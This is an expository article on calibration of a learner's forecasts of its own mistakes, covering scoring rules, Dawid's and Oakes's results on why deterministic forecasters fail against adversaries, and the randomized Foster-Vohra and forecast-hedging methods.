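# Calibration About One's Own Mistakes Under Adversarial Conditions

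## What it means for a learner to be calibrated about its mistakes

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. A single rainy day after a 30% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated, but sixty rainy days after a hundred such forecasts would. Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the usual definition, by the statistician Philip Dawid, in *Calibration*. It takes all the days on which the forecast was close to some value and compares that value with the share of those days on which it rained.

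A learner can make the same kind of forecast about its own answers. A learner here is anything that answers questions and then finds out whether each answer was right, such as a student with an answer key, an image classifier or a language model. With each answer it gives an error forecast, its probability that the answer is wrong. If the learner is calibrated, about 20% of the answers with a 20% error forecast turn out wrong. Papers on language models usually use the probability that the answer is right, which they call confidence. Confidence is one minus the error forecast, and using it instead leaves all the scores below unchanged.

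Calibrated forecasts are useful even to people who know nothing else about the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If forecasts everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule in every city, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the local forecaster. Similarly, if a learner's error forecasts are calibrated, someone who relies on its answers can send every answer with an error forecast above 30% to a second reader and expect that, over many answers, at most about 30% of the rest are wrong.

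### The game and the calibration error

The theory models this as a game of T rounds. In each round the learner answers a question, states an error forecast, and then learns the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. A forecaster is any rule that assigns a probability to the next yes-or-no outcome given the history so far. The learner contains such a rule, and the mathematics doesn't depend on how the learner finds its answers, so theorems about forecasting rain also apply to forecasting mistakes.

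To score the record after T rounds, sort the rounds by error forecast. Let $n_T(p)$ be the number of rounds with error forecast $p$, and $m_T(p)$ the number of those rounds in which the answer was wrong. Forecasting $p$ on $n_T(p)$ occasions amounts to predicting $p \cdot n_T(p)$ mistakes. The calibration error, as Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, write it, adds up the gaps between actual and predicted mistakes:

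$$\mathrm{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \left| m_T(p) - p \cdot n_T(p) \right|$$

The total calibration error is at most T, the number of forecasts. A learner reaches this maximum by forecasting a 0% chance of a mistake every time and always making one. Dividing the total by T gives the average calibration error, which is between 0 and 1. A learner does well in a long game if its total error grows more slowly than T, because the average then goes to zero.

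Since the absolute value applies to each group separately, too many mistakes at 20% cannot cancel too few at 60%. Each group contains only identical forecasts, so 20% and 20.1% belong to separate groups. If a forecaster never repeated a number, each round would form its own group and comparing frequencies would be pointless. Foster and Vohra therefore restrict the forecaster to a fixed finite list, such as the multiples of 10%, and note that many weather forecasters do something similar.

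### Two learners with the same calibration error

Suppose learners A and B each answer ten questions and get four wrong. Learner A forecasts a 20% chance of error on each of five answers, one of which is wrong, and a 60% chance on each of the other five, three of which are wrong. It predicted 0.2 × 5 = 1 mistake in the first group and 0.6 × 5 = 3 in the second, so its calibration error is 0. Learner B forecasts a 40% chance of error on each of its ten answers. It predicted four mistakes and made four, so its calibration error is also 0.

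Learner A is more useful. Anyone with time to check five answers would check A's second group and find three of the four mistakes, whereas B's forecasts don't indicate which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, warns that a model can, like B, look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy on every question while giving no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

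The Brier score, from Glenn Brier's 1950 article on weather forecasts, does separate the two learners. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. In A's first group, the one wrong answer contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the four right answers 0.04 each, for a total of 0.80. In the second group, the three wrong answers contribute 0.16 each and the two right ones 0.36 each, for a total of 1.20. A's total over ten answers is therefore 2.00, and its Brier score is 0.20. Learner B's four wrong answers contribute 0.36 each and its six right answers 0.16 each, for a total of 2.40 and a Brier score of 0.24.

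The difference comes from an identity that holds inside each group. If the error forecast is $p$ and a share $r$ of the group's answers is wrong, then the group's mean squared error is

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)p^2 = (p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the forecast and the fraction of answers in the group that were right. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Averaging these terms over the groups, weighted by size, splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a sorting part. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call the sorting part the refinement score and read it as a measure of expertise, because a forecaster who knows something about the subject can group similar cases. In their terms, a forecaster assigns each case to a bin and labels the bin.

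A third learner, C, shows that a learner can do one of the two jobs without the other. It sorts its answers just as A does but labels the groups 10% and 90%.

| Learner | Error forecasts | Mistakes | Calibration error | Calibration part | Sorting part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on five, 60% on five | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 40% on ten | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
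| C | 10% on five, 90% on five | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

C ends up with a worse Brier score than B, although it knows as much as A about where its mistakes are. Its trouble is easy to repair once the record is in: change 10% to 20% and 90% to 60%, and C becomes A. No relabelling helps B, because B has only one group. (The calibration part squares the gaps where the calibration error takes absolute values, so the two columns differ for C. The average calibration error goes to zero exactly when the calibration part does.)

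Many papers split the sorting part further. In this example, a forecaster who always states the overall error rate scores 0.24. The papers subtract from that score the improvement that sorting brings, which they call resolution or discrimination. A's resolution is 0.04 and B's is zero.

The same pattern appears in real systems. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of estimating whether the answers of a small, 2-billion-parameter model were correct. The model's stated confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 0.07, but it took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers and had a resolution of 0.012. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a much larger calibration error, 0.22, but a resolution of 0.064. The Brier scores were nearly equal, 0.15 and 0.16, because the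 classifier's worse calibration offset its better sorting, as happens with C. The classifier was still the best method they tried for deciding which answers to let through without human review.

Improving calibration can make a classifier's predictions worse overall. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a correction method for image classifiers that replaces each stated class probability with the frequency observed among similar past cases. Averaged over seven classifiers on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score, where lower is better, to about a seventh. But the total Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%, because the correction merged cases that the classifiers had distinguished.

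Much of the theory concerns calibration alone, even though the Brier score is the better test, partly because no forecaster can guarantee a good Brier score against an opponent. If a fair coin decides whether each answer is wrong, every forecaster has an expected Brier score of at least 0.25, because none can tell which answers will be wrong. A forecaster can still be calibrated in this case by saying 50% each time, since about half the answers will be wrong.

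### Who moves first, and what the adversary sees

The opponent in the theory is an adversary who decides the outcomes and wants the forecaster to look miscalibrated. A deterministic forecaster is one whose next forecast is fixed by the history, so that anyone who knows the rule and the history can compute it. A randomized forecaster draws its forecast from a probability distribution: after some history it might say 20% with probability two thirds and 30% with probability one third. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, set out the order of moves, which for a learner's error forecasts comes to this:

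1. The learner gives its answer, and the forecaster chooses a distribution over error forecasts on the basis of the history.
2. The adversary, who knows that distribution, decides whether the answer will count as wrong, or with what probability it will.
3. The forecaster draws its error forecast from the distribution, and chance settles the outcome if the adversary left it to chance. Neither draw can influence the other.
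4. Both players see the forecast and the outcome, and the next round begins.

In some papers, such as Ji and Gu's *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026), the two players move simultaneously instead, but the game there is the same in substance. The adversary may be tailored to the forecaster's method and may use the whole history, so it can work out the forecast's distribution, but the outcome cannot depend on the current draw.

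A deterministic forecaster's distribution in step 1 puts all its weight on one number, so the adversary knows the forecast before choosing the outcome. A randomized forecaster loses its protection if the forecast is drawn before step 2 and the adversary learns the result. Gupta and Ramdas point out that the adversary can then keep the average calibration error from shrinking, as it can against a deterministic forecaster. The draw needs to stay secret only until the adversary has chosen the outcome.

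Adversaries also differ in whether they can react to earlier rounds. An adaptive adversary can choose each outcome based on all earlier forecasts and outcomes, while an oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first forecast. Any guarantee against adaptive adversaries also covers oblivious ones, since an adaptive adversary can ignore what it sees. If the forecaster is deterministic, an oblivious adversary that knows the forecaster's rule is just as powerful as an adaptive one, because it can simulate the forecaster in advance and write down the same outcomes the adaptive adversary would have produced.

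The theoretical adversary can decide whether an answer is wrong, an assumption that deliberately gives it more power than a real examiner has. A real examiner could come close by keeping a copy of the learner and searching for questions that it gets wrong while forecasting a low chance of error, but such questions might run out. Foster and Hart describe the adversary as another way of taking the worst case, so a forecaster that stays calibrated against it does so without assumptions about how its mistakes arise.

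### Every sequence, or one distribution

In machine learning, calibration usually means something else. Resin gives the standard set-up: cases and their true labels come from one joint probability distribution, and a forecaster is calibrated if the probability of the event, given the forecast, equals the forecast. For error forecasts this reads

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{error forecast} = p) = p$$

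The formula does not involve time. If the condition fails, the repair that turned C into A works, at least with enough data. We count how often the answers at each forecast value were wrong and use those frequencies as the new labels. The old frequencies are a good guide to the new ones because old and new cases come from the same distribution. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) notes that the popular recalibration methods all implicitly assume independent cases from one distribution.

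A guarantee on all sequences drops that assumption. The forecaster commits to a rule, the adversary may then do anything the order of moves allows, and the average calibration error must still become small. Foster and Hart call a forecaster ε-calibrated if

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \; \sup_{\text{outcomes}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\mathrm{calerr}(T)}{T} \right] \le \varepsilon$$

where the expectation is over the forecaster's own random draws. The supremum stands inside the limit, so how many rounds the forecaster needs cannot depend on which sequence it meets. One relabelling fitted to old data cannot deliver this, because the correct label for a group may be 20% this month and 50% the next.

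In a simple example of a changing source, adapted from Dagan and colleagues, a learner gets every answer wrong in the first half of the game and every answer right in the second, while always giving itself a 50% chance of being right. Its calibration error is zero at the end, but its average calibration error at the halfway point was 0.5, the maximum for a constant 50% forecast. A forecaster with a calibration guarantee on all sequences could not have had an error this large halfway through a long game, because the adversary might have kept making every answer wrong.

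The stronger guarantee is also narrower, because it covers only past answers. With a fixed distribution, calibration also applies to future answers, so those with a 20% error forecast have, on average, a 20% chance of being wrong. Against an adversary, the guarantee ensures that past forecasts agree with past error frequencies after enough rounds. It gives no assurance about the current answer, which may have no true probability of being wrong until the adversary has moved.

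Every deterministic forecaster has some sequence of outcomes on which its average calibration error does not go to zero. Gupta and Ramdas credit this result to 1985 papers by Oakes and by Dawid. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a randomized forecaster can make its expected average calibration error arbitrarily small against any adversary that chooses each outcome before seeing that round's random draw.

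## Why an adversary who reads the forecast defeats every deterministic forecaster

The impossibility result grew out of a question about Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible sequences of outcomes, and forecasts each outcome by its conditional probability given the history. Such a forecaster is deterministic, because the prior and the history determine the next forecast. It is also coherent, meaning that no combination of bets that are fair by its probabilities guarantees it a loss. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what a coherent forecaster should think about its own calibration.

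### A coherent forecaster is certain of its own calibration

Suppose someone checks the record on a selection of rounds, such as all rounds with a forecast near 30% or all rounds right after a mistake. Any selection rule is allowed as long as it decides whether to include a round before the outcome is known, since otherwise the checker could pick only the wrong answers. Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many rounds, then under the forecaster's own prior, the gap between the average forecast and the share of 1s in those rounds shrinks to zero with probability one.

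The proof is short. Let $p_i$ be the forecast and $y_i$ the outcome in the $i$-th selected round. According to the prior, the difference $y_i - p_i$ has mean zero given everything that came before, and its variance is at most 1/4. Dawid divides each difference by its position in the selection and adds up the results:

$$U_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{y_i - p_i}{i}$$

The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24. The sum is a martingale, and a martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the differences goes to zero.

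The theorem requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who learns every earlier outcome always expects to be calibrated, but one without feedback expects this only under further conditions. For example, if ten answers all rest on one belief that has a 20% chance of being false, a forecaster without feedback can coherently give each answer a 20% chance of being wrong while knowing that either all ten or none will be wrong.

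The theorem holds even if the prior is bad. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated.

Dawid found the consequences troubling. Suppose a coherent forecaster with feedback has given a 20% error forecast to 1,000 answers, and 500 of them were wrong. The natural repair, forecasting 50% from now on wherever the old rule gives 20%, would be incoherent. The rule's 20% for the next answer already takes the 1,000 results into account, so changing it to 50% would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence. A coherent forecaster can learn from experience, but its prior determines in advance how its forecasts respond to any history.

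In Dawid's own example, a forecaster names the median of its distribution for tomorrow's temperature every day. By definition, it gives a 50% chance that the temperature will exceed the median, whatever happened before, so it treats these events like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster must still give 50% for the next day, even though it gave such a result a probability below one in a billion.

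Every coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, even though miscalibration happens all the time. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that nothing that might really happen should get probability zero. Dawid therefore proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a medical diagnosis program, and revise or replace them when their record goes bad. He conceded that this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. Kadane saw no reason to change course later, because a prior already specifies how to respond to every possible history. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about calibration in the limit.

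Only a prior that is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes would remove the conflict, because it would never need correcting. Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a prior could exist.

### Oakes's one-page answer

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question in a single page. He took an arbitrary prior and described a source of outcomes that looks up the prior's forecast $x$ in each round and then produces a 1 with a different probability, $f(x)$:

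$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 - x & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2} < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

After a forecast of 20% the true probability is 70%, after 50% it is 100%, and after 80% it is 20%. No forecast $x$ equals its true probability $f(x)$, because $f(x)$ is $x + 1/2$ when $x$ is at most one half, and $1 - x$, which is less than one half, when $x$ is greater. If the forecaster uses some value $a$ infinitely often, the outcomes in those rounds are independent draws that equal 1 with probability $f(a)$, so the share of 1s approaches $f(a)$ instead of $a$. Oakes's argument uses only the forecasts, so it applies to any deterministic forecaster that uses some value infinitely often, coherent or not.

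The adversary's function from forecasts to probabilities has to jump somewhere, as it does at one half, because any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself leaves at least one number unchanged. A forecaster that announced that number would be right.

Oakes's source causes little calibration error when forecasts are just above the jump. If a forecaster always announces 51%, the true probability is 49%, so its average calibration error settles at 0.02. The example shows that no deterministic forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on every sequence, but this forecaster comes close against Oakes's source.

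### The outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below one half

In a comment printed directly after Oakes's note, Dawid gave a simpler counterexample, which doesn't involve chance. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, states it as a rule that fixes the outcome $y_i$ of round $i$ from the forecast $p_i$:

$$y_i = 1 \ \text{ when } p_i < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad y_i = 0 \ \text{ when } p_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

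The forecaster that always announces 51% now sees nothing but 0s, and its average calibration error is 0.51.

Every deterministic forecaster does at least about this badly. The outcome depends only on the forecast, so all rounds with the same forecast $p$ have the same outcome. If $p$ is below one half, all $n_T(p)$ of those rounds end in 1, and the gap between actual and predicted 1s is $(1-p)\,n_T(p)$. If $p$ is one half or more, they all end in 0, and the gap is $p \cdot n_T(p)$. In both cases the gap is at least half the number of rounds, so

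$$\mathrm{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p < 1/2} (1-p)\, n_T(p) + \sum_{p \ge 1/2} p \, n_T(p) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_p n_T(p) = \frac{T}{2}$$

The bound holds after every round, not only in the limit. No adversary can guarantee more than T/2 against all deterministic forecasters, because a forecaster that always announces 50% never has a larger error. Ignoring all evidence is therefore an optimal deterministic strategy in this game. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) gives $T^{2/3}$, up to a constant factor, as the classical bound on a randomized forecaster's expected error. Over a million rounds, T/2 is 500,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

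For example, a learner that uses Laplace's rule of succession forecasts an error with probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ mistakes in $n$ answers. Dawid used this rule as an example in 1982 because a coherent forecaster arrives at it by treating the outcomes as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely.

| Round | Mistakes so far | Error forecast | Adversary's choice | Gap in this round |
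|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | right (0) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | wrong (1) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | right (0) | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | wrong (1) | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | right (0) | 0.50 |

The three rounds at 1/2 form one group with 1.5 predicted mistakes and none observed, a gap of 1.5. Adding the gaps of 0.67 and 0.60 from the other two groups gives a calibration error of about 2.77, above the guaranteed 2.5.

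If the game continues, right and wrong answers alternate forever, and from round 50 on every error forecast lies between 49% and 50%. A checker who pools these forecasts finds half the answers wrong and concludes that the learner is well calibrated. The checker can detect the miscalibration only by separating forecasts of exactly 50% from those just below, or by using one of the selections that Dawid's theorem allows. For instance, in the round right after each mistake, the learner forecasts a 50% chance of error but is always right.

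Perchet similarly observes in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) that when forecasts near 50% are split about evenly above and below it, the frequencies in a small interval around 50% look correct, so small changes in the definition of calibration matter a great deal. Foster and Hart prove that deterministic forecasters can pass tests that pool nearby values smoothly, but coarser groups alone don't help. Even with just two groups, forecasts below one half and all others, the total gap is at least T/2, because every outcome is above its forecast in the lower group and below it in the upper group.

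### What the adversary has to be able to compute

To carry out Dawid's construction, the adversary only needs to know whether the next forecast is above or below one half. It can find out by running the forecaster's rule, so T rounds take about as much computation as running the forecaster T times, plus one comparison per round. Therefore, if a computer program can produce the forecasts, another program can produce the sequence that defeats them.

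So no computable forecaster can be calibrated even on all computable sequences. A forecaster using the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable sequence, does learn to predict each of them, but no program can compute this prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that computable approximations to it are not guaranteed to converge.

A deterministic forecaster is safe from an adversary that cannot work out its forecasts, for example because they take more computation than the adversary has available. Randomizing also protects the forecaster, without relying on the adversary's limits, as the next section shows. The construction can also arise within a single reasoner, which might have to assign a probability to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half".

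### An examiner with a copy of the learner

For error forecasts, Dawid's adversary makes the learner's answer wrong whenever the learner forecasts success and right whenever it forecasts failure. An examiner with a copy of the learner can imitate this adversary by testing questions privately and then asking only those where the result contradicts the forecast.

Good calibration on a large pool of questions does not protect a learner from an examiner who chooses which of them to ask. Suppose the learner forecasts a 20% chance of error on each of 1,000 questions in the pool and gets 200 wrong, and forecasts a 70% chance on each of another 1,000 and gets 700 wrong. Its calibration error on the pool is zero. The examiner then asks only the 200 questions from the first group that the learner gets wrong and the 300 from the second that it gets right. The learner predicted 40 mistakes on those 200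 questions and made 200, and it predicted 210 on the other 300 and made none. The gaps are 160 and 210, so the average calibration error over the 500 questions is 0.74.

This calculation assumes that the learner doesn't adjust its forecasts during the exam. A learner that adjusts will soon raise its error forecast for the first group, perhaps to 90%. The examiner can then switch to the 800 questions in that group that the learner answers correctly. Dawid's adversary therefore needs both unexpected mistakes and unexpected correct answers. If it could produce only unexpected mistakes, a learner could become calibrated by predicting a mistake every time.

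To do this, the examiner needs a copy of the learner with the same history, the correct answers, and a free choice of questions. Only groups that mix right and wrong answers provide suitable questions, so there would be none if the learner forecast a 0% chance of error for every right answer and 100% for every wrong one. A learner that improves during the exam may also stop making the mistakes the examiner was relying on. The T/2 bound applies in full only if the examiner can find a suitable question after every possible history. Ordinary users who ask whatever they want to know don't select questions this way.

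### Is certainty of calibration immodest?

Every coherent forecaster is thus certain of being calibrated, yet every one fails on some sequence. How much this matters depends on how common such sequences are. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster fails on uncountably many. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot proved that, in a topological sense, every forecaster fails on nearly all sequences.

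Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding any finite number of 0s and 1s to a growing sequence. Player 2 wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated, and on each turn uses Dawid's rule, choosing 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Player 2 continues until the average outcome differs from the average forecast by at least a quarter, among either the low forecasts or the high ones. A turn three times as long as the sequence so far is always enough. Player 1 can close this gap on the next turn, but Player 2 can always reopen it, so the gap never settles at zero. By a theorem about such games, Player 2's success means that the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, which topologists consider negligible. Belot concludes that if rationality requires coherence, it requires people to be certain that they will succeed at a task where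 they know success is rare.

One reply is that the bad sequences are negligible in another sense, since the forecaster's prior gives them probability zero. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) extended this reply to the sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. Each computable prior gives the set of these sequences probability zero. The sequence from Dawid's own construction has prior probability zero because the adversary always picks an outcome to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half, so the prior probability of its first T choices is at most $2^{-T}$. The adversary's choices in the five rounds in the table have prior probability 1/60.

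This reply is convincing if the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts. It is weak against an examiner with a copy, because the examiner's procedure produces the sequences that the prior rules out. A coherent learner can't adapt to this either. Even after a thousand rounds in which every outcome went against its forecast, it must still give a probability of at most one half that the next one will.

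Other critics reject Belot's measure of what is typical. In a topologically typical sequence the share of 1s never settles down, because Player 2 could also alternate ever longer runs of 1s and 0s. By this standard, someone who expects a fair coin to land heads about half the time in the long run expects something atypical. Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that the topological conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme prior opinions about, for example, long-run frequencies. They were responding to a companion argument in Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), which criticized Bayesians for being certain that they will converge to the truth. Even by the topological standard, results about convergence are mixed. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* (2024) identified several classes of problems in which convergence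 is typical, and showed that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not. Calibration is a harder case for Bayesians because Belot's theorem covers every forecaster.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld doubted that long-run calibration can validate one coherent opinion over another, since every coherent forecaster who receives feedback is already sure of passing that test. *The calibration question* (1984) likewise dismisses limiting frequencies as irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event, and proposes a definition under which every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated.

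An outsider who sees the outcomes can learn something from the test, although Seidenfeld is right that a forecaster cannot use it to choose among coherent opinions in advance. Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that both pass his 1985 version of the test on the same outcomes must eventually agree. So if two coherent forecasters disagree forever, at least one is miscalibrated, even though each was certain of being calibrated. No finite record can prove which one, however, as Kadane's point about limits implies.

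## How a randomized forecaster stays calibrated against any adversary

Dawid's adversary wins because it can compute the next forecast. If the forecaster draws its forecast at random, the adversary can compute only how likely each forecast is. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomized forecaster can keep its expected average calibration error arbitrarily close to zero in the long run against such an adversary.

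Foster and Vohra circulated this theorem in a technical report in 1991 but took seven years to publish it. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, the game theorist Sergiu Hart (2023) recalls that many journals turned the paper down without review, saying the result "cannot be true". Their disbelief is understandable, since the theorem guarantees calibration even if the forecaster knows nothing about the subject and faces an opponent trying to make its forecasts miscalibrated. The first proof was also very long, but Hart offered a much shorter one at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem in 1995.

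### Hart's minimax proof

Hart starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices. After each history, the forecaster can calculate the probability that the next outcome is 1 and announce it. These forecasts are the true probabilities, so over many rounds the observed frequencies match them.

The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, so Hart uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's move after every possible history, and a mixed strategy is a lottery over such plans. For the calibration game, the theorem implies that if the forecaster has a reply to each mixed strategy of the adversary that keeps the expected error at or below some level, then it also has a single mixed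 strategy that keeps it at or below that level against all of them.

In ordinary logic this step is a fallacy. As Hart notes, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The step is valid here because the game is finite and the players can use lotteries, and fails if either condition is missing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. That player has a winning reply to heads and another to tails, but neither reply beats both. The player can be sure of an even chance only by tossing the coin. A deterministic forecaster facing Dawid's adversary is like a matching-pennies player who must announce each move in advance.

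Hart makes the calibration game finite by fixing the number of rounds and restricting forecasts to a grid, such as the multiples of 10%. A forecaster that knows the adversary's strategy rounds the true probability to the nearest grid value, so it forecasts 70% whenever the true probability is between 65% and 75%. If it makes this forecast often enough, chance will move the observed frequency by no more than about a further 5 points, so between 60% and 80% of those outcomes will be 1s. The same holds for every forecast it uses often, which gives an average calibration error of at most about 10%. The minimax theorem then guarantees a single mixed strategy that does as well against every adversary.

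### Why N³ rounds are enough

The argument also shows how long the game has to be. Hart uses a grid of N values, 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N), so every probability is within 1/(2N) of a grid value. For N = 10, the values are 5%, 15%, …, 95%.

Let $p_t$ be the true probability of a 1 in round $t$, given the history and the adversary's strategy, let $c_t$ be the rounded forecast and $y_t$ the outcome. The difference between outcome and forecast has two parts:

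$$y_t - c_t = (y_t - p_t) + (p_t - c_t)$$

The second part, the rounding error, is at most 1/(2N) in every round, so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the average calibration error.

The first part is luck. For a grid value $d$, let $L(d)$ be the sum of $y_t - p_t$ over the $n(d)$ rounds in which the forecast was $d$. As in Dawid's proof about coherent forecasters, each term has mean zero given the history and a variance of at most 1/4. Products of terms from different rounds average to zero, because the earlier term is already known when the later one still has mean zero. Hence

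$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(d)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[n(d)], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|L(d)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n(d)]}$$

The expected numbers of rounds add up to T. The sum of their square roots is largest when the rounds are spread evenly, with T/N at each grid value, and then it equals $\sqrt{NT}$. Luck therefore adds at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$ to the expected calibration error. Dividing by T and adding the rounding error gives

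$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{calerr}(T)}{T}\right] \le \frac{1}{2N} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}$$

With T = N³, the second term is also 1/(2N), and the bound is 1/N. So 1,000 rounds are enough for an expected average error of 10%, and a million for 1%. The variance is well below 1/4 when the probability is near 0 or 1, and a sharper estimate of it lowers the 1,000 rounds to 760.

A forecaster that rounds to a grid of N values needs about N³ rounds to bring its average calibration error down to 1/N. If the adversary picks each round's probability uniformly between 0 and 1, the forecaster uses each value about T/N times in T rounds, and it takes about N² observations to bring a frequency within 1/N of its probability. An average error of 1/N over N³ rounds is a total calibration error of N², or $T^{2/3}$. Later work such as *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$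 Error Bound* (2026) has improved this classical rate slightly.

Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not construct one. In principle, one could find it by solving the game, but the game is enormous. In Foster and Vohra's 2011 version of the proof, a plan specifies a forecast for every possible sequence of earlier outcomes. With eleven possible forecasts and only ten rounds, there are 1,023 such sequences and therefore 11 to the power of 1,023 plans, a number with more than a thousand digits.

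### Forecast hedging, a procedure that can be run

Foster and Hart gave a procedure in 2021 that needs only a table of past results and a little arithmetic. The forecasts lie on the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each grid value $x$, the forecaster tracks the gap $G(x)$, which is the number of 1s that followed the forecast $x$ minus $x$ times the number of times $x was forecast. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute gaps. The sum of their squares, S, is easier to work with, and keeping S small relative to T², where T is the number of forecasts made, keeps the average calibration error small.

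If the forecaster announces $x$ and the outcome is $y$, only the gap at $x$ changes, and S changes by

$$\left(G(x) + y - x\right)^2 - G(x)^2 = 2\,G(x)\,(y - x) + (y - x)^2$$

The last term is at most 1, so over the whole game these terms add at most T, which is negligible compared with T². The first-order term, $2G(x)(y-x)$, may not be negligible, because gaps can grow as the game goes on. The forecaster aims to keep this term close to zero on average, whatever $y$ is.

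If some grid value has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. The first-order term is then zero for either outcome, so the adversary gains nothing by predicting the forecast.

If no gap is zero, the gap at 0% must be positive, because there cannot be fewer than zero 1s, and the gap at 100% must be negative, because there cannot be more 1s than outcomes. So there are two neighbouring grid values, the lower with a positive gap and the upper with a negative one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

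For example, suppose a learner forecasts its chance of error in multiples of 10%. It has made 3 more mistakes than predicted when it forecast 40%, and 2 fewer than predicted when it forecast 50%. The gaps are +3 and −2, so it forecasts 40% with probability 2/5 and 50% with probability 3/5. The table shows the first-order change in S for each combination.

| Outcome | If the forecast is 40% (probability 2/5) | If the forecast is 50% (probability 3/5) | Expected change |
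|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (1) | 2 × 3 × 0.6 = +3.6 | 2 × (−2) × 0.5 = −2.0 | +0.24 |
| Right (0) | 2 × 3 × (−0.4) = −2.4 | 2 × (−2) × (−0.5) = +2.0 | +0.24 |

To first order, the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. A mistake worsens the record at 40% but would improve the record at 50%, and a right answer does the reverse. With the small squared terms included, S rises on average by 0.53 after a mistake and by 0.45 after a right answer. Foster and Vohra quote a similar remark by Schervish, that the more forecasts an adversary tries to discredit at once, the more opportunity forecasters have to look good.

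The 0.24 depends on the grid spacing. The probabilities balance the two gaps, since 2/5 × 3 and 3/5 × 2 are both 1.2. If the two forecasts were the same number, the products would cancel. Because the forecasts are 0.1 apart, the remainder is 2 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.24. On a grid of whole percentages, with the same gaps at 40% and 41%, the remainder would be 0.024.

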